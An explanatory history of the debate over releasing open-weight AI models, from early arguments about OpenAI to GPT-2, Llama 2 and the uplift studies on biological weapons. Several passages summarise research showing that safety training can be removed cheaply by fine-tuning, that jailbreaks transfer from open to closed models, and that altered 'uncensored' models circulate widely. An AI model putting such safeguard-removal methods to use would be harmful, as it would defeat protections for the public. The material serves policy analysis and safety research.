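# How real open-weight models changed the offense-defense debate over AI openness

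## 2015 to 2022: The argument over open AI before there was evidence

The debate over open AI is about whether developers of powerful AI models should let anyone download them, or should keep them on their own servers and offer access from there. Supporters of release argue that it spreads the benefits, lets outsiders study the technology and keeps a few companies or governments from holding all of it. Opponents argue that some people will use the models to do harm, and that developers cannot recall a model once they release it. The dispute took shape in 2015, when no AI system could write a passable page of prose, so both camps reasoned from principle and from analogies with nuclear weapons, software and germs. Language models capable enough to test the arguments did not become freely available until 2023.

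### What a developer releases

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function predicts the next word of a text well. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on a suitable computer and can also alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service, where the developer can watch what they do and stop them.

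People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of data to change its behavior. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, described a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write new reviews for a given star rating and product category. Safety training works in a similar way and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards include filters, monitoring and account bans. All of these safeguards are meant to limit uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they had before. An alarming answer from a chatbot gives no uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same information.

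Developers cannot recall released weights. They can delete the download page, but not the copies on other people's disks, which work as well as the original. They also cannot see how people use those copies. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's machines, where the developer can log them, filter them or close the account. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing back, so the developer cannot easily enforce a license that forbids misuse. The only safeguards that come with a download are those built into the weights, and the user can change those with further training.

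An accidental leak is as permanent as a deliberate release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak ended any precaution that depended on a longer wait.

### The case for spreading AI widely

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them that month. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the interview at length and then attacks it.

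Altman said in the interview that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence. He and Musk argued that it would then matter how many such systems existed and who had them. Musk thought many AIs would probably be better than a small number, especially if each was tied to an individual person's will. Altman worried about a single system vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad owner got hold of it. OpenAI would therefore make whatever it developed available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good, that humanity already restrains its bad members by collective force, and that many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way.

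That last step assumes, though neither man said so, that defending is not much harder than attacking. Good people may well outnumber bad ones, but their numbers would not be enough if one attacker with an AI could do damage in an afternoon that a million defenders with the same AI would need ten years to prevent or repair. Altman's argument works only if many defenders can outweigh a few attackers, which depends on the kind of attack.

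But critics sometimes forgot that Altman's argument was comparative. He claimed only that a world with many AIs would cope better with attacks than a world with one. To refute him, a critic has to show that wide distribution would turn out worse than concentration, which takes more than pointing out that some people will misuse an open model.

### Alexander, Sutskever and Bostrom

Alexander tried to show that six days after the interview. He wrote that a Dr. Evil who could steer the first superintelligence would be good news, because it would mean that somebody could steer it. He worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who moves faster because he skips the testing. The only hope, he argued, had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. Open publication ruins that hope because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's unfinished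 work and switch it on, which lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

This argument depends on two conditions, both of which Alexander stated explicitly. One is a hard takeoff, a jump from feeble to superhuman AI so fast that ordinary people would have useful AIs only briefly, if ever. The other is a hard control problem, meaning that a powerful AI will not reliably do what its makers intended and may resist correction. He conceded that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy. He then argued that the plan's benefit was too small to justify the risk, because societies had lived with Microsoft's dominance, governments could break up monopolies, and even a world run by Google would be far less bad than human extinction. He gave no probability for either condition, so a reader who doubted the hard takeoff could accept his reasoning and still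 side with Altman.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, made another argument against the takeoff premise, which was that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, a careless person with the plans still could not do much with them. That was a fair reply about plans, but it is weaker against released weights, because training takes the most computing power and anyone who downloads the weights can skip it.

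On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed the essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be "actually very dangerous". The email chain, which became a document in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). OpenAI had promised to share everything only three weeks earlier, but in private its founders already treated the promise as temporary. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, restated Alexander's scenario accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that once the field got "closer to building AI", OpenAI would do well to "start being less open". The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly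 the medium term because it would help with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange against him when he sued.

The longest treatment of the question was Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Bostrom judged nearly every form of openness desirable in the near term because it speeds the spread of useful technology, but he worried about the final stage of the race to develop AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers are close together, and a leader that spends, for example, six months building and testing a control mechanism loses its lead. Similarly, only a developer far ahead can adopt a safety measure that makes its AI slower and still stay in front.

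Bostrom also disputed the unstated premise in Altman's reply, writing that at some stage of technology offense may beat defense. His example was an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. With many independent actors, someone would eventually release it, and each additional actor with access would make that more likely. He also doubted that many AIs could be trusted to police one another, because open development would encourage laboratories to build on the same code, and their systems might then share the same flaw.

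He considered a compromise, in which a laboratory starts open and closes later, but thought it would weaken the strongest reason for openness, which was to promise that nobody would monopolize advanced AI. A promise that a laboratory can withdraw at the critical moment is not worth much. He added in a footnote that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, starting open gives up an option.

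| Position | What to withhold | When | What to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk and Altman, December 2015 (in public) | Nothing | Never | Everything OpenAI develops |
| Alexander, December 2015 | AI designs and research findings, which "probably" should be no more open than nuclear weapons | If a hard takeoff and a hard control problem are serious possibilities | No list; he saw the sense of openness if progress is slow and control easy |
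| Sutskever, January 2016 | The science | As AI gets closer; he set no date or test | Everything at first, to help recruitment; the fruits of AI afterward |
| Bostrom, 2016 (tentatively) | Source code and science, possibly information on capabilities; also code for autonomous weapons | In the late stages, when the control problem becomes critical | Safety techniques, goals and governance throughout; almost everything in the near term |

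Nobody in the table set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that would trigger stronger safeguards or rule out open release. The phrase "closer to building AI" doesn't specify a level, so people could disagree for years about how close they were. Nor did anyone single out trained weights. They feared that a rival would read the research and build something reckless. Apart from Levy's Dr. Evil, they hardly considered a criminal who downloads a finished model and asks it for help. Safety researchers also disagreed among themselves, as Krakovna (2016) observed that August in *Clopen AI*, and many of them feared concentrated power, with good reason.

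### Offense, defense and the price of a patch

Altman's reply implicitly raised the question of whether attackers or defenders gain once a technology has spread. Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance, meaning the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to the balance when both sides get more resources, which is close to what happens when everyone receives the same model.

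Their case of software shows the mechanism. Suppose a system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defenders' effort is enough to find D, each side searching at random. Defenders fix what they find, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that they missed. While A and D are no larger than N, the expected number is

A × (N − D) / N.

If a system has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender search with equal effort, each finding two, the attacker ends up with an average of 1.6 usable flaws that the defender hasn't found. That average rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Increasing both sides' search power equally therefore helps the attacker at first, then the defender, who leaves fewer and fewer flaws unfound. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for armies along a border.

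So Altman's premise can be true of a technology at one date and false at another. Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers on the rising part of the curve and defenders on the falling part, and in 2019 no one could tell which part applied to a given model. The result also depends on its assumptions, which in the simple version are that no new flaws appear during the contest and that defenders repair every flaw they find. The same article found no turning point for missile attacks, where more missiles on both sides probably just favor the attacker because defenders cannot fill the sky with their own. It left pathogen attacks to future work. A shorter companion piece, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), called the effect of AI "highly uncertain" and noted that most analysts before 1914 had failed to foresee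 how machine guns and barbed wire would help the defense.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied the idea to publications instead of weapons, asking whether a given disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. They asked whether an attacker could have got the knowledge anyway and whether he could use it. The people who gain most are in what they called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is released. Code matters most to people of modest skill, and weights matter most to people who could not pay to train the model. For defenders, they asked whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

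Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more in software than in biology. Publishing a software flaw usually gives defenders what they need to fix it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it worldwide. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus helps defenders much less, because knowing about the danger does not supply a remedy where none exists. Some viruses resist vaccines, and there was still none for HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe made the same point about nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

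Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had taken their rules of thumb about publication almost entirely from computer security. But many misuses of AI exploit people rather than software. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, for example, they exploited employees' trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, and thought the economic and scientific benefits of openness might still justify publishing.

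They also rejected a popular defense of publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Later writers on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, took nearly the opposite position.

### GPT-2: the first trial of withholding

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared fake news, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. It released only a small version, with 124 million weights, and called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Larger versions followed in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full 1.5 billion came out on November 5, as Synced (2019) reported. *On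 the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says this staged release was meant "to buy time".

Many specialists disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative within a day of the announcement; some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show how easy it was. One of them pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often withhold details of a software flaw for only about a month. That delay gives the vendor time to write a patch, but GPT-2 had no vendor in this sense, and it was unclear what a patch would be.

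During the nine months, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with the ideology it was trained on. In a Cornell study that OpenAI summarized in August, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI's best detector recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but the company had said that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. If errors were equally common on genuine and generated text, a 95 percent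 detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

The paper introducing Grover, a similar model built to generate fake news, had argued that releasing large generators helps people detect their output. Solaiman and colleagues got better detection from a different type of model, one that does not generate text, trained on samples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published such samples in May, including some from the versions it was still withholding. Outsiders could therefore do much of the work on detection without the weights, using only the model's output.

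To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussions of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and these had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

Either side could easily quote that sentence, but it supports very little. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would not show up there. For most of the period only the smaller models were public, so quiet forums could mean that withholding the larger ones worked or that they had never posed much danger, and nobody had a comparison group to tell which. The withholding was also incomplete. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that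 had replicated GPT-2, and its own report accepted that motivated actors could reproduce the model whatever the company did.

GPT-2 also provided little evidence on the questions that later mattered most. It had no safety training, so it was no test of whether safety training survives release. Its feared harms were spam and propaganda, which do damage gradually, so a year with little apparent harm was poor evidence about a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. The episode did show that a developer can slow a release, learn something in the meantime and persuade a few others to do the same. The Grover team and the company Hugging Face both held back models of their own. The developer also chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly so that auditors would not fear losing access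 after an unflattering report.

### What nobody could yet measure

At the end of 2022 the disagreement rested on factual questions that had no answers, because no open-weight model was capable enough to supply them:

- How long does safety training last once outsiders hold the weights, and what does it cost them to remove it?
- How much uplift does a model give a person who wants to make a biological weapon, compared with the internet and a library? Does it help novices, who lack the basics, or only people who are already close?
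- In hacking, do attackers or defenders gain first when both get the same model, and how quickly do defenders actually patch what it finds?
- How far behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day, do open-weight models trail? If the gap is a few months, keeping one model closed buys a few months.
- Can a developer leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights before release, so that there is nothing for fine-tuning to bring back?
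- If someone did serious harm with a downloaded model, would anyone be able to tell?

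## 2023: Llama spreads and its safety training proves cheap to remove

Researchers answered the question about safety training within a year. Weights for capable models from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, became public twice in 2023, and the second set included safety training that researchers could test.

LLaMA first spread through a leak. In February, Meta announced the four language models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On Friday, March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (2023), LLaMA was now the most powerful language model available to the public, and on benchmarks it equaled or beat GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI kept closed. Chris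 Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because outsiders who respected the rules still had to apply while malicious ones could use the link. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried that because nobody knew what such models could do, each one in wide circulation gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous ability.

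On June 6, 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They granted that open models help safety research and keep a few companies from dominating the field, but complained that Meta seemed to have done little to stop LLaMA from helping with crime. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators also argued that, at least for the time being, a company could update and control a centralized model more effectively than an open one. They asked whether Meta had guidelines for keeping a model from the public, for example when it was "highly capable of performing particular tasks". They were in effect asking about a capability threshold, though they did not specify a level.

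### Llama 2 and its safeguards

Meta released Llama 2 deliberately on July 18, 2023, free for research and commercial use, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each size came in two forms, a pretrained model that had learned only to continue text and a chat model with safety training. Meta (2023) said it believed the open approach was also safer, because thousands of outsiders would find problems and help fix them. It reported that testers inside and outside the company had tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and that it had used the results for more safety training. It also published a guide for developers and a policy that prohibited certain uses.

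In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported that human raters had judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and that the models appeared to be on par with some closed ones. They had tuned the models to avoid topics such as cybercrime. They held back a version with 34 billion weights because they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. That delay makes sense if people who download a model will use it in roughly the form that was tested, but it offers much less protection against someone who intends to change the model first.

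In the following months several groups of researchers examined how well the safety training lasted. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarize the results:

- Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight chat model for under $200 of computing.
- Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-weight version, also for under $200, and the model kept its performance.
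- Yang and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with about a hundred examples.
- Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data was enough to weaken refusals.
- Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4, through the company's own fine-tuning service.

Removing the safety training cost far less than making the model. Touvron and colleagues reported that training the 70-billion-weight version took about 1.7 million hours of specialized chip time. Even at a dollar an hour, that comes to $1.7 million, more than 8,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent. Not every attacker has to pay the $200, because one person can alter a model and upload the result for everyone else.

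The result of Qi and colleagues differs in kind because it involves no attacker. A company that adapts a chat model to answer questions about its products could weaken the refusals without meaning to or noticing. Touvron and colleagues had told developers to do their own safety testing before deploying Llama 2, and this finding gave developers a good reason to do so.

### From removable refusals to dangerous release

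At a closed US Senate forum on September 13, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the model then answered prompts with instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. His prepared speech had cited red-teaming and the guides for developers as Llama 2's protections (Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*). Two people familiar with the meeting described the exchange to the *Washington Post*, and the Press Herald carried the report.

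Both men could have been right. Harris was talking about how easily the refusals came off, and Zuckerberg about whether there was anything behind them. Written out, the argument against release has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. A determined attacker will therefore have a model that tries to answer whatever he asks.
3. The model can give him dangerous help that he could not get otherwise.

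If all three premises are true, releasing the weights makes an attack easier. The experiments of 2023 established the first and made the second hard to deny, but they did not test the third. When a model answers a question about pathogens, this shows that it no longer refuses, but the answer may still be wrong, too vague to follow, or available in any university library. Testing the third premise requires having experts check the answers and then comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, and Harris's demonstration did neither.

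There was some reason to think the third premise was false of Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest version scored 29.9 percent on a programming test on which GPT-4 scored 67 percent. A year later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the evidence on open weights. *Public Safety* (2024), a chapter of that review, concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over the internet for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That conclusion was firmer than the evidence allowed, since the same chapter calls the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear". NTIA also expected that future models might be more dangerous.

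The third premise is easier to satisfy when the harm lies in the output itself, because an image generator needs no secret knowledge to produce an illegal picture. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an assessment that many governments back, states that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The argument from removable safeguards holds for that harm, and the evidence is of actual misuse. Fraud is a less clear case. A swindler can write a letter from a fictitious son without help, so a language model mostly saves him time, although that may matter a great deal if he wants to send a million letters.

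It also follows from the first two premises alone that a developer who wants to know whether a release is safe has to ask what the model can do once its refusals are gone. This conclusion is much weaker than "do not release", and people on both sides could accept it. Toh and Jain point out that a developer tests one model while the public may use any number of altered descendants, which nobody has to test. The ratings on 2,000 hostile prompts were evidence of how Llama 2 would respond to ordinary users, but very poor evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

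### What the defenders of release replied

The academics Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar (2023) gave the fullest reply that December, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They thought critics had misunderstood the purpose of safety training. It keeps a chatbot from insulting a user unprovoked, and it hinders casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages but won't bother to install and alter a model. They called it "pointless" against an adversary who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model, and a scammer can use the open models already in circulation, which no new law can take back. On this view, the 2023 experiments had broken a defense that nobody should have relied on against such attackers. They concluded that society has to prepare for models without safeguards anyway, and should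 protect attackers' targets, such as social media and software.

This is persuasive for the harms they had chiefly in mind. The models of 2023 were already good enough for scams and disinformation, so withholding a slightly better one would have achieved little. But the reply fails for an ability that no released model yet has. The advice to protect the target also works better for software than for human bodies because, as Shevlane and Dafoe had argued in 2020, defenders can patch a program in weeks but may have no remedy for a biological virus. The finding about harmless data is also a problem for Narayanan and colleagues' own position. They considered protection against accidents the main benefit of safety training, but some users lose that protection if ordinary customization weakens refusals.

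Defenders also replied that removing refusals adds no new ability. That is true, but anyone who holds the weights can also train the model to do more. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model of DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

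Their other reply was that closed models have the same weakness. Users can get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and Zhan and colleagues had shown that a paying customer could also do it by fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same argument, noting that researchers had altered the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as Llama 2. Most commercial developers sell fine-tuning, so restricting downloads would remove one way to exploit the weakness without fixing it. The point is valid but limited, since critics who compare an altered Llama 2 with a perfectly obedient GPT-4 overlook the ways GPT-4's own safeguards can fail.

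### Repair and revocation

Critics answered that the developer of a closed model can respond after an attack. The senators had made this point in June 2023, before any of the experiments. Toh and Jain write that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke the customer's access, but can do neither with open weights. The GPT-4 that Zhan and colleagues altered, for example, remained on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could switch it off. The provider can also inspect the data that customers send for fine-tuning and mix in examples that reinforce safety. NTIA found that such measures do not reliably work once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

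The value of being able to revoke access depends on the harm. Closing an account after a week will interrupt a fraud campaign, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already copied. Closed access therefore protects most against misuse that requires repeated access to the model. Building a weapon would probably take many questions over a long period, giving a provider several chances to notice if it was looking. The critics' answer assumes a vigilant provider, but a provider that is able to detect an attack may still miss it.

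Open and closed models also affect each other's security. NTIA noted that a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Attackers can use open weights to develop attacks on closed systems without testing them where the provider might notice, and researchers can use the same weights to find and report the flaws.

### Whether the finding still holds

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that malicious users can still disable them by further training. Their report also supports part of the case for open models, since attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, although that rate has been falling. Removing safeguards from open-weight models does not seem to have become harder since Llama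 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to do it.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this kind of tampering. Bengio and colleagues were uncertain how well these methods work in real use, partly because it is hard to test a safeguard against every possible attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) repeats the judgment that the work is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has given better results, because it leaves less for an attacker to recover.

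Models with their safeguards removed have become easy to find, so a user does not need the skill to make one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original collections of these altered models and 8,164 redistributions. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which the same paper cites, found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. The top 5 percent of producers accounted for 60 percent of the models, so hosting sites could make altered models harder to find by acting against relatively few accounts. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from such sites is a significant barrier to casual users, though a motivated person can still get a copy elsewhere.

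The models have changed far more than the safeguards. Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4 when Meta released it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the frontier. It also recommends judging an open-weight model's worst-case risk by the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. An altered model can now do much more than Llama 2 could, so Zuckerberg's reply to Harris needs retesting with each generation of models.

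## 2023 to 2024: The first studies of help with biological weapons

Zuckerberg had told Harris that anyone could find the same information on the internet. Researchers can test a claim like that with an uplift study. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with the internet alone and one with the internet and a language model. Both groups attempt the same task under the same time limit. Experts then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

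Random assignment keeps the better biologists from ending up in one group, and blind scoring prevents graders' opinions of chatbots from affecting the scores. The control group, which uses only the internet, matters even more, because without it researchers can't separate what the model added from what participants could have found with a search engine.

Four studies appeared between June 2023 and January 2024, and only the last two had a control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports a second MIT exercise, which used an altered Llama 2. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*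 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how RAND, a US research institute, tested teams of planners. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a trial of 100 people working alone.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Three groups of three or four non-scientists, for one hour | None | The groups' own reports | Every group got relevant information |
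| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people, from novices to graduate students in biology, for one to three hours | Llama 2 with its safety training intact | Chat logs, checked against a private list | Nobody got everything needed; one person came very close |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, for seven weeks and up to 80 hours a person | Four of the teams had only the internet | Eight experts, on a 9-point scale | Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower; not significant |
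| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, for up to five hours | Half of each group had only the internet | Blind grading, on 10-point scales | Accuracy rose 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |

### The two MIT exercises

The students in the first exercise had no background in the life sciences, although their course had already introduced them to the idea of a deliberate pandemic. They asked GPT-4 and several other chatbots how someone might cause one. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. The exercise could not support such a broad conclusion, because it had no control group or detailed records and the students could use search engines alongside the chatbots. Soice and colleagues call it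 a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet reliably walk a novice through causing a pandemic.

Gopal and colleagues wanted to know whether the safeguards on a future model would matter if its developer released the weights. They used Llama 2 as a stand-in for that model. Participants posed as terrorists and stated their intentions openly, because even with its imperfect safety training, Llama 2 would nearly always refuse such blatant requests, much as a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse subtle ones. The participants also put the same requests to a version of Llama 2 without the safety training. The ordinary model almost always refused, the altered version nearly always tried to answer, and all but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful.

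That comparison measures the effect of refusals. It cannot measure uplift, because every participant had both models and nobody worked with the internet alone. The scoring also made the altered model look more useful to a novice than it was. When participants failed to get an item on the list, the researchers asked the altered model for it, and each time it could supply the answer. But the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognize a false reply, whereas the participants had lost considerable time to the model's errors. The follow-up tests showed that the model contained the information, but not that a beginner could extract it.

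### The missing control group

The best-known criticism came from an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, in the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn followed the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about releasing highly capable models, and found that a surprising number led back to the MIT classroom exercise. A number of AI researchers shared the essay on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

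1a3orn proposed two requirements for evidence against open models. First, the model must supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, which is close to what other writers were starting to call marginal risk. Second, lacking that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. Governments do not censor physics textbooks to prevent nuclear weapons, because refined uranium is much harder to get than knowledge of physics. If knowledge is only a small part of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplies all of that knowledge removes only that part of the difficulty.

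Gopal and colleagues met neither requirement. They had compiled their list from public sources, so experts could evidently find everything on it, and they did not test how much a novice could find. They had anticipated the objection and answered that their claim did not depend on secret information, because people use language models for things they could look up anyway, and how easy something is affects what people do. 1a3orn replied that if good internet search had arrived only in 2020, someone could have made the same argument, nearly word for word, for outlawing search engines. 1a3orn also complained that no result of the experiment could have counted in favor of open models.

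One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*. The author agreed that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is a cheap expert tutor as well as a source of facts. The author suggested that skeptics who were confident that models would not help with weapons should consider whether they would also bet on models having almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years.

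This large concession meant the experiment showed only that someone can strip a model's refusals, which other researchers had already established. The rest of the case was a forecast, though a reasonable one, since a model that helps a student design a legitimate experiment will probably help someone malicious too. 1a3orn, for their part, acknowledged having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models.

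The discussion also raised a problem that better experiments would not solve. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organization where several of the MIT researchers worked, pointed out that people in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and the employee admitted that the people who hold it can misread it. A skeptic replied that an organization asking for laws based on secret information should pay critics it trusts to examine its reasoning.

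### RAND's teams

Mouton and colleagues included a control group. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and gave each scenario to three teams. The control team had only the internet, and the others also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security judged whether each plan was feasible. The final score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that was very weak on either could not score well.

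The internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, and the teams with a model scored 3.30. Teams with one of the models did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with the other did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan came close to being workable. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the models they tested.

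That conclusion depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. Suppose 25 people work with the internet alone and 25 with a model, and one person in the first group and four in the second produce a workable answer. The success rate is four times as high with the model, but even if the model made no difference and the same five people would have succeeded in either group, chance alone would put at least four of them in the model group about 17 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if chance would produce one like it less than 5 percent of the time, so they would report no significant effect. With the same proportions in groups of 250, ten successes against forty, they could rule out chance almost completely.

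Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a model raised the success rate from 4 to 16 percent, a trial with 25 people in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the trial would miss the effect, and the result could be reported as showing that the model made no difference.

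RAND's main comparison had only 12 teams. Its published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of using a model that runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore decent evidence that a model does not turn a bad plan into a good one, but it provides almost no evidence against a modest improvement. Mouton and colleagues said they could have detected a change of about one point, and estimated that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect a change of 0.22.

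Mouton and colleagues also concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. Three teams outside the main comparison all had a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around refusals, scored highest, though fewer experts judged its plan and they skipped a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Judging from its chat logs, this team seems to have owed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature.

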